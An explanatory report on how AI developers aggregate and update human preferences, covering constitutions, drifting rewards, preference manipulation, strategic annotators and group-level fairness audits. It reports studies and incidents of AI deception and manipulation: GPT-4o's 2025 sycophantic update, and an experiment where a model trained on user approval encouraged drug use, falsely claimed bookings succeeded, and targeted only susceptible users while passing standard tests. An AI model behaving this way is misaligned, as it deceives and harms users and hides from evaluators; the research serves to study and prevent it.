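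Bell and colleagues compared the resulting constitution with one produced by Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method in which a language model guesses the principles behind people's choices without seeing their reasons. Survey participants preferred the new constitution, both for their own use and for governing AI widely, and considered it more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic. When the researchers trained models on the two constitutions, benchmark scores hardly differed, but the model trained on the new one emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more.

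This is encouraging evidence for the new constitution, but weaker evidence for the method used to write it. The new constitution drew on general statements of values that the older method never received, so we would expect it to sound more principled. The survey also asked people about the documents, and people who like a constitution may not like the model trained on it.

The method treats minority views unevenly. For the PRISM statements, the second step uses clustering designed to keep smaller groups' values represented, with the number of clusters set so that each should cover at least three statements. But the last step favours candidates near the centre of opinion, as a rough stand-in for consensus, so it may drop a minority view that the clustering kept.

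### How principles compare with combined rewards

Written principles have an advantage in legitimacy, but a smaller one than the word "constitution" suggests. According to Schuster and Kilov, people can have reason to accept a decision they disagree with because the decision-maker probably knows better, as a surgeon might, or because the procedure was fair, as in an election. They imagine that the public debates and votes on principles for an AI system that advises judges. After training, the system recommends long prison sentences for minor drug offences. Voters couldn't have predicted this from the principles, and they can't trace how training produced it. Schuster and Kilov conclude that the vote gives people a reason to accept the principles but not the recommended sentences.

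They raise the same objection to RLHF, where the people who supply judgments have no text to debate. For both approaches, they would rely on democratic oversight of AI systems and on reasons that people can challenge, as with the decisions of public health officials. A published document makes such challenges easier because people can point to the sentence that a system seems to have violated or that they want changed.

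Combined rewards are more precise than written principles. A reward model can balance many small considerations at once, while two careful readers of a principle may reach opposite conclusions. This supports the approach described earlier, in which developers use comparisons to teach qualities such as tone but write down firm limits.

Neither agreeing on principles nor combining preferences automatically protects minorities. A written right can protect a few people against a majority that would gain from ignoring it, as with the copyright holders' veto, but a consensus process is unlikely to adopt such a right if the majority objects. In the Polis exercise, the statement about marginalised communities was among those that divided the two groups. When such a subject comes up, a model trained only on agreed principles has to fall back on its earlier training or on a vaguer principle. A reward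 that gives priority to the worst-off group addresses the conflict explicitly, provided developers have measured that group's utility well.

Written principles are easier to revise than a reward model fitted to anonymous comparisons. Someone can change a sentence and publish the new version for others to compare with the old one, whereas the reward model may need new data before it can reflect a different view. Changing the AI system itself takes longer in either case. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and it acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the text. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible, partly to find where its models still depart from them.

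## Updating the objective when people respond to it

Written principles and learned rewards both describe what people wanted at a particular time. The second claim in the case for changing how rewards are designed is that developers should revise them as circumstances change. Few people would defend keeping a reward forever, but a revision can make a system worse if people's feedback changed because the system influenced them or because they were trying to influence the system.

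### Why a reward goes out of date

Suppose a robotaxi company fitted its reward to people's judgments two years ago. Any of four changes could have made it outdated:

- **New situations.** The city has opened a tram line, and the training data contain no clips of cars crossing the tracks.
- **New stakeholders.** The cars now serve a district with a school, and nobody has asked the parents there.
- **Changed norms.** Most people used to accept a car passing a cyclist with a metre to spare, and now they consider it dangerous.
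- **Preferences that the system changed.** After two years of fast routing through side streets, residents have stopped letting their children play outside. They complain less, although the streets are no safer.

Developers have to collect new comparisons for new situations, add annotators when there are new stakeholders, and replace old labels when norms change. The residents' case is harder because their complaints have become milder out of resignation, and a reward fitted to those complaints would count the change as approval.

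To tell these cases apart, developers can ask the original annotators to judge some of the old clips again. If their answers are the same, the old data are probably sound but incomplete. If the answers differ, comparing them with answers from a similar city without robotaxis would suggest whether the cars caused the change.

### Ways to update

With periodic relabelling, developers collect new judgments every few months, refit the reward and train a new policy. They can test each version before release, but it will lag behind events. Continuous feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot, is faster and costs almost nothing. However, it comes only from users who choose to rate, and the system may have just influenced them. Developers can also keep the objectives and change only their weights, which may not require retraining.

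In *Dynamic Value Alignment through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) tried re-weighting on a simulated traffic light where two one-way roads cross. They trained one model to minimise stops and another to minimise waiting. When the first model had sole control, it never switched the light, so cars on one road never stopped and cars on the other waited forever. The second switched the light constantly, which caused many stops.

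The combined system polls approaching drivers every five seconds about which objective they prefer. Each model rates the two possible actions, with ratings that add up to 1, and the votes determine how much each model counts. Suppose four of six drivers vote for fewer stops:

| Objective | Weight | Keep the lights | Switch the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer stops | 4/6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shorter waits | 2/6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
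| Weighted average | | 0.43 | **0.57** |

Most drivers voted for fewer stops, but the lights still switch because switching raises the waiting model's score much more than it lowers the stopping model's. If the majority's objective had received all the weight, the lights would not have switched.

In the simulations, the combined system avoided both extremes, and proportional weights generally worked better than giving the majority all the weight. A single model trained on an equally weighted sum of the objectives still produced almost no stops and very long waits. In light traffic, though, a model trained on a product of the two objectives did better than voting.

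Each simulated driver had a fixed preference, and only the mix of drivers at the junction changed. The study therefore shows a system adapting to new stakeholders. Korecki and colleagues leave changes in individual preferences to future work.

Updating too slowly can itself influence people. In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, three Google DeepMind researchers model users whose circumstances gradually or suddenly begin to favour different values. The users learn from experience, but each has a personal assistant that pulls them back towards the values it has recorded for them. Without social influence or random changes, the model's equations imply that under steady drift a user falls behind by

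(speed of drift / user's learning rate) × (1 + assistant's pull / assistant's update rate).

If the pull is 0.2 and the update rate is 0.05, the user is five times as far behind as they would be without the assistant. At an update rate of 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as far behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in and therefore favour assistants that adapt. They add that users may keep trusting an assistant that agrees with them even when both lag behind the world. This is a mathematical illustration that assumes some set of values suits each environment best.

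### When the system changes what people want

Fast updating has a different problem if the system benefits from changing its users. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by letting a person's reward function depend on their "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and can be changed by the system's actions. Designers must then decide whether to judge the system by what the person wanted earlier, wants at the time, or wants later.

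Suppose an app chooses what to show someone on each of two days. If it shows anything except news on the first day, the person's tastes change by the second. The value of each kind of video is:

| | News | Slanted commentary | Conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tastes | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Changed tastes | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The best plan depends on which tastes the designers use:

| Plan for the two days | Both days judged by original tastes | Each day judged by that day's tastes | Both days judged by second-day tastes |
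|---|---|---|---|
| News, then news | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Commentary, then conspiracy | 5 | **12** | 11 |
| Conspiracy, then conspiracy | 2 | 9 | **16** |

None of the other six plans does better in any column. Judging by current or later tastes rewards the app for changing the person. Under current tastes, the app even scores higher by making the change gradually, because commentary loses only one point on the first day, while conspiracy videos would lose four.

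Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise clicks over time to the middle column, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. They liken standard RLHF to the last column, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

Using the original tastes can also cause harm, although it seems safer. If the person already has the changed tastes when the app arrives, this standard favours conspiracy videos on both days. Retraining may not help, because the person would ask for the same videos again. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would make him miserable.

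Making the system plan less far ahead can reduce its incentive to change people. If the app planned for only a single day and was judged by current tastes, it would show news. In Carroll and colleagues' example, showing a man conspiracy theories loses 100 points the first time and earns 100 each time after that, so the total is positive only over three or more steps. They prove for a simple class of cases that a system judged by current wishes will always have a reason to change people if a changed person gives higher average rewards than an unchanged one and the system plans far enough ahead. But short planning can encourage clickbait, which gains clicks today and loses users' trust later.

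Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each can either reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. If the person in the example would otherwise watch the same news elsewhere, this objective allows only the policy of showing news on both days.

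That rule also blocks influence that people might welcome. If the three kinds of video were pop songs, musicals and opera, the same numbers would describe someone who comes to love opera. The mathematics is the same for education and manipulation, so someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

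OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

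A small change in weights can change which answer the reward favors. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to showing whether those ratings were misleading. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users inappropriately.

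The incident doesn't show how much harm the ratings alone caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Evidence about training on user feedback

Experiments can isolate the effect of ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted it to. When a booking tool failed, it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

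In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Such a model could look safe on average while harming the people most easily influenced. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference after training.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Language models played all the users, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many people would.

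Some evidence comes from real people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about a past conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its responses 9% higher for quality and trusted it more. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people and similar effects on willingness to make amends.

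In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. In separate data from users who gave feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and they accept that some people may want to defer to an AI. But some users who sent messages the model had written for them soon regretted it, which an immediate rating of the draft would have missed.

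Other research suggests that preference data in general are a smaller cause of sycophancy than these results might imply. In Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta calculated how often people's preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | All comparisons | Answers to invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
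|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Agreement is often appropriate, so the last column is more informative. Chatbot Arena, where the users themselves vote, stands out. This may be because people are more lenient when an answer agrees with them personally, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models can become more sycophantic without further training. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

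In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that some conflicting results come from the measurements. Counting how often a model changes its answer does not separate the effect of the user's claim from how firmly the model held its original answer.

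These findings are compatible with Williams and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues studied preference datasets prepared in advance, so the models could not learn which individual users reward flattery, as they can when developers repeatedly train them on live ratings. Avoiding such ratings would remove one cause of sycophancy, but developers would still have to look for it in their other training data.

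### When people answer strategically

People can also try to change the system. Suppose three annotators score two responses from 0 to 10, and the developers choose the one with the higher average:

| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Annotator 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Annotator 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 4.67 | **6.33** |

If everyone is honest, Y wins. But if annotator 1 gives X a 10 and Y a 0, X wins by 6.00 to 4.67. Annotator 1 gains one point of true utility, while annotator 3 loses seven.

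If all three exaggerate in this way, X wins by 6.67 to 3.33. The scores then record only which response each person prefers, so averaging them amounts to a majority vote. Developers who collected ratings to learn how strongly people feel would lose that information.

Choosing a different voting rule can't remove the problem in general. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings, at least three options can win, and nobody can ever gain by lying, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one person's favourite always wins.

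The theorem doesn't apply to two options, where a simple majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Korecki and colleagues rely on this when they assume drivers vote honestly between two objectives. But their argument requires drivers to care about the objectives for everyone. A driver at a red light who normally prefers fewer stops could vote for shorter waits just to get a green light.

### Making honesty the best policy

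A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that two methods described earlier, Zhong and colleagues' welfare method and MaxMin-RLHF, aren't strategyproof. In the worst case, one annotator can make the welfare method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

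Full protection can also greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility. The reason is similar to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, in that a strategyproof rule might always follow one annotator or else choose only between two fixed options. Both fixed options may be bad. If the rule follows one annotator in a group of ten and the other nine get nothing from that person's favourite, average utility can be a tenth of what was achievable.

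They therefore propose a method that is approximately strategyproof:

1. Fit a separate linear reward to each annotator's comparisons, with a range of plausible weights for each feature.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights. Doing this throughout the plausible ranges gives a set of possible group rewards.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in that set.

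The median resists exaggeration. With the three annotators above, the median scores are 6 for X and 5 for Y, and no annotator can get a better result by lying. But the median ignores how strongly annotator 3 prefers Y, so X wins even though Y has the higher average.

The method avoids the worst-case limit by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently. This might be reasonable for tone and length, but less so for length and detail, since a detailed answer is rarely short. Under the paper's assumptions, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so halving it takes four times as many. The shortfall in welfare is roughly bounded by

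√(d/k) + c·k·√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and c depends on how well those comparisons cover the best policy. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten times as many annotators, each would need about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

### Do annotators have the motive and the means?

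These results show what strategic annotators could do, but they don't measure how often annotators are strategic. Most paid contractors have little reason to lie, since they may never use the finished model. They are probably more tempted to work quickly or guess what the company wants. If 40 contractors share the work equally, each supplies only 2.5% of the labels, although someone with strong political views might still try to influence the model's answers about politics.

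Users of a public chatbot have more at stake, because they will use the next version. One person's ratings hardly matter among millions, so the main risk comes from organised groups. Williams and colleagues list deliberate steering among the reasons user feedback may be unreliable. The motive to steer is strongest when a few known representatives act for large interests, as when a taxi company and a residents' association negotiate a robotaxi's reward weights.

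A personal reward mostly removes users' reason to misstate their preferences, since doing so gets them a worse system. But it doesn't protect them from the system's influence, and it gives the system more information about how to influence them.

### Safeguards for updating

Developers can keep a core of rules that routine feedback cannot change, such as not lying about whether a booking succeeded. Enforcing these rules outside the weighted reward helps, because otherwise a new signal can weaken them even if nobody edits them. OpenAI believes a new signal weakened its main one in this way. The core rules may still need revision, but changing them should require a separate decision with published reasons.

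Developers should also log every change to the data, the reward signals and their weights, and test the changes both separately and together, since each part of the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself. It is also useful to keep the previous version ready, which let OpenAI finish withdrawing the update in about a day. After the incident, OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

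Developers should set the strictest limits on learning from people whom the system may have influenced. They can use thumbs-down ratings to find conversations to review without using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. They can also have people outside the conversation judge the answers, and ask users a week later whether the advice helped. Outside judges can make mistakes and users' later reports can still reflect the system's influence, but neither depends only on how a user felt just after reading the answer.

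Developers could detect gradual changes in preferences by comparing users of the updated system with a randomly chosen group who keep the old version. If only the first group's preferences shift, the update probably caused the change, and developers should decide whether that influence is acceptable before training on the new answers. The old version may have influenced people too, so a group that doesn't use the system at all would be a better comparison where one exists. For a robotaxi, that group could be people in a similar district that the cars don't yet serve.

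## Testing whether the result serves every group

Developers usually judge an updated reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out human judgments it predicts correctly. A reward model can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of what a small group wants. Developers also have to test the trained policy, because it can serve a minority badly even when the reward describes everyone's preferences correctly.

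### What an average can hide

Suppose a reward model agrees with 80% of all judgments. One group supplies a tenth of the data, and the model agrees with only 20% of that group's judgments. It must then agree with about 87% of everyone else's, since

0.9 × 0.867 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.80.

This reward matches the group's choices less often than a coin toss, which would match half of them. Dropping the group from the test would raise overall accuracy from 80% to 87%. Smaller groups are even easier to miss. If a group supplies 1% of the data, a model could be wrong about every one of its judgments and still have an overall accuracy less than one point below its accuracy for everyone else.

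Accuracy counts every pair equally, as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does for hand-written rewards. Averaging the two groups' accuracies instead gives 53%, and reporting the accuracy for the worst-served group gives 20%. Wu and Bodhwani say that none of these summaries is always correct, and that the choice should depend on what the developers claim. Developers who claim to serve every group need to report the 20% figure, because it shows how well the worst-served group fares.

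### Five checks

| Check | What failure looks like | Which choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement by group | One group's figure is clearly lower, even allowing for sampling error | Whose judgments to collect and how much each counts |
| Calibration | The reward predicts 90% support where people split 60 to 40 | Majority labels, forced choices or the use of a single score |
| Near-copies | Adding paraphrases of one response reorders the others | How to sample candidates, or whether to weight them by similarity |
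| Influence | A group's data barely affect the policy, although its members want something different | The rule for combining preferences, and the drift penalty |
| People who gave no feedback | Scores or outcomes get worse for people whom the annotators don't represent | Recruitment of affected people, and written limits |

### Agreement by group

If the small group supplied 100 test judgments, the standard error of its 20% agreement rate would be 4 percentage points, and the true figure would probably lie between 12% and 28%. Two agreements out of ten would be much weaker evidence, because random guessing would produce two or fewer about one time in 18. These calculations treat the judgments as independent, but if five people supplied all 100, the result would mostly describe those five people rather than the group.

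When developers test many groups, chance alone can make a reward look less accurate for some of them. If a reward's true accuracy were 80% for each of 20 groups, and each group supplied 100 judgments, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 72% or 73%. Developers should therefore test the lowest-scoring group again on new data before changing the reward.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) audited seven open reward models using American opinion surveys and the PRISM dataset. It converted each model's rewards for the possible answers into percentages, then compared these with the answers people gave. On PRISM, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect. The models were more alike in which groups they matched best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of the American groups. They came closest to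 people from the South with less formal education, and did worse for some religious groups and people with more extreme political ideologies. Some models also favoured stereotyped answers, and prompting them to take a group's perspective didn't remove their biases.

A weakness of the method is that multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten would make the model's apparent opinions far more extreme without changing its ranking of answers. A model with small rewards gives every answer a similar percentage, so it looks closest to whichever group is most divided. This may partly explain the poor match with ideological groups, whose members probably answer more alike. The seven models date from 2023, so current models may lean differently.

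### Calibration to the real split

A calibrated reward predicts 60% support for a response that 60% of people prefer. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because a reward that predicts 99% support for that response agrees with as many judgments as one that predicts 60%.

Opinion is often closely divided on contested questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that in 56.8% of the question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey answers, no answer had more than 60% support. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgments per example on open-ended requests and found that reward models and language-model judges matched people's ratings less well when annotators' preferences differed, even though the responses were of similar overall quality.

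Developers should also check rare answers separately. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only 10 percentage points of probability, but it leaves out an answer that one person in ten chose.

Forced choices can hide agreement as well as disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (June 2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues let 20 Malaysians mark any number of responses as acceptable. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so keeping only the winner would have discarded at least one that most raters accepted. The response in position C won for only 14 prompts, including tie-breaks, but had majority support for 73.

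Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses, which is close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people were willing to accept several answers, but not that they converged on particular ones. Their written reasons are better evidence of convergence. For example, on a question about using Malay in a private company, two of the three raters accepted a response that explained the tension between national identity and office norms, although a more pragmatic one won. The study had too few participants to estimate how common this is in Malaysia.

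### Near-copies and the influence of each group's data

To test for the near-copy effect, developers can add paraphrases to some candidate sets, refit the reward and check whether the order of unrelated responses changes. Procaccia and colleagues' weighted loss is one possible fix, but it needs a reliable measure of similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, where identical texts score 1. A filter that merged all answers above 0.8 would therefore remove some that express different ideas.

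The most direct test of influence is to retrain without a group's data and compare the results for everyone. Repeated retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers also use influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight of one judgment would affect performance on a chosen validation set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) explains that the choice of validation set determines what the method detects. A set that favours concise responses can expose judgments that pushed the reward towards long ones. By the same logic, a set of one group's judgments could show whose data are making the reward worse for that group.

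An August 2026 paper applies this idea to people's welfare. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's utility from a system relative to choosing between responses at random. Person n's influence on person m is then

(m's utility when training includes n's data) − (m's utility when it doesn't).

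Under standard training, the effects on total welfare of giving individual judgments slightly more weight provably average out to zero. The weights may still not be the best for welfare, because some judgments may deserve more weight and others less. With the best weights, no such small change would increase welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences for 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. Standard RLHF and maximising average utility each left some annotators worse off than random choice would have. Setting a minimum utility for everyone prevented this but lowered the average.

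Their measurements of one person's influence on another were much less reliable. They divided each person's comparisons into two random halves, calculated the influences from each half and correlated the results:

| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 0.90 |
| Food donations | 45 | 0.46 |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 0.39 |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 69 | 0.08 |

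With the amount of data available for language models, a list of the most harmful or helpful annotators would be mostly noise. Adding up each group's influence should cancel some of that noise, but developers should repeat the split-half test on the group totals before acting on them.

### People who gave no feedback

One way to test how a reward treats people outside the sample is to change only the person a prompt describes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) did this with a recent open reward model, sampling 16 responses per prompt and keeping those that needed no rewording after the change. On average, the model scored identical responses higher when the prompt said "white" or "male".

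Adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt has no effect when training compares only responses to that prompt. But the paper also found that the reward model gave higher scores to content tailored to the demographic in the prompt, and training reinforces this tailoring.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), an audit of reward models for images, found that race, gender and their combination predicted an image's score. Optimising for these scores changed who appeared in the images. The people who disappear from the images may never have used the system or rated anything.

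Swapping identities can't detect a harm that falls on everyone in the same position. A misleading eviction letter may be equally bad for tenants of every race. To find such harms, developers need to have tenants or their advisers judge the letters and to gather evidence of what happened after landlords sent them.

### Why the policy needs its own tests

Even a reward that passes all these checks can produce a policy that almost never gives the minority's preferred answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) named the extreme case "preference collapse" and showed that it can occur with a perfect reward model.

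Suppose a share p of people prefer response y to y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model with η = 1, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The best policy for the usual training objective then has

π(y)/π(y′) = (π₀(y)/π₀(y′)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ).

If the starting model gives both responses equally often, y's share after training is:

| People who prefer y | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
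| 60% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. Raising it to 1 would match the public's split only if the starting model favored neither response. If that model gave y′ nine times as often as y, the policy would give y 31% of the time, even though 80% of people prefer it.

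The drift penalty causes this because it does two jobs at once, rewarding variety and keeping the policy close to the starting model. Slocum and colleagues give variety its own weight, α, which changes the best policy to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(λ/α) × exp(r(y)/α).

With α = 1 and λ = 0.1, y would appear 76% of the time in the last example. In practice, the best results came with α between λ and 1, because quality fell when variety was pushed too far. Noise may be one reason. Annotators of the Helpful and Harmless data disagreed 37% of the time, and where disagreement comes from mistakes, favouring the majority removes errors. Collapse is a failure when the disagreement is lasting and the minority's answer is reasonable, so developers should first ask some people the same question twice to see whether their answers change.

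Xiao and colleagues tested a related method on two small language models and reduced the divergence between policy and reward model by 29% and 41%. This divergence measures how closely the policy follows the reward model, so a policy could score well while reproducing a reward that misrepresents a group.

A policy can also fail in ways that comparisons don't reveal. *ECHO* (2026) describes models whose generated text collapsed while they still ranked held-out pairs correctly. The cause was a shift in the network's internal state that affected preferred and rejected responses alike, and the training loss barely penalised this shift. Across training runs, ranking accuracy correlated negatively (−0.78) with an outside judge's scores. Developers therefore have to generate answers and compare how often each kind appears with how many people want it. They should do this after every training stage,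 because *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some model families lose most of their variety before preference training begins.

Similarity scores are a poor substitute for that comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same open-ended prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and took this as a sign of collapse. They compared these scores with scores for answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to be less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues used a fairer baseline, pairs of answers with different ideas. The original answers passed 0.8 only two to three times as often as those pairs did. Neither team collected answers from people.

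### Which claims a study can support

In their October 2026 survey, Wu and Bodhwani ask what evidence would justify claiming that a system represents varied preferences. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both what the system should do about disagreement and which real population it should be compared with. None of these tested whether a system covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable.

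| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The system presents the range of reasonable views | People confirm the views, and the test counts both missing and unsupported ones | Many different answers |
| The system can adopt a group's perspective | Its answers move closer to those that group members gave | Its answers change when the prompt names the group |
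| The system reflects a population | Its answers match the population's frequencies, including for rare answers | It gives the majority's answer |

For the first claim, suppose people support five views and a system lists eight, including four of those five. It covers 80% of the supported views, but half of its list has no support. Listing more views could raise coverage while also increasing the share of the list without support.

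Wu and Bodhwani want every study to report its aim, whom it sampled, how it collected the judgments and candidate responses, how it obtained the model's answers and which measure it used to test its claim. Results for subgroups should include the number of people and the uncertainty. By this standard, *Hidden Consensus* supports a claim about what forced choices can conceal, and Elle's audit supports a claim about how seven models answer survey questions, but neither shows how well a deployed system serves Malaysians or Southerners.

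### Weak points of the tests

Many fairness tests use models or programs in place of people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tested a remedy on 60 simulated raters in three equal groups, each programmed to prefer one kind of answer (concise, detailed or technical) 80–85% of the time. Such a test can show whether a method finds groups that are known to exist, but real groups may overlap, differ in size or not exist at all. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a benchmark in which 15 language models playing survey respondents gave less varied answers than people did across seven surveys. A reward could therefore pass a test on simulated people because minority views were missing from it.

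Demographic labels are a weak guide to people's views, and someone can be in the minority for reasons that no label records. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) considers users who differ from the majority on formality, detail and style at once. If 60% of people were in the majority on each of these three traits, and the traits were unrelated, only 22% would be in the majority on all three. To find people the reward serves badly without relying on labels, developers could use half of each annotator's answers to form groups, then measure the reward's accuracy for each group on the other half. Using the same answers for both steps would exaggerate the differences between groups.

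Standard benchmarks usually assume that each item has one right answer. Elle notes that reward models score above 95% on RewardBench, a popular benchmark of this kind. On an item that divides people 60 to 40, no single ranking can agree with more than 60% of them, so models can score this high only if the benchmark leaves out most disagreements or records one side as correct. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but for contested requests a benchmark could keep every rater's answer and score a model against the observed split, or let raters accept several responses and count as correct any that most of them accept.
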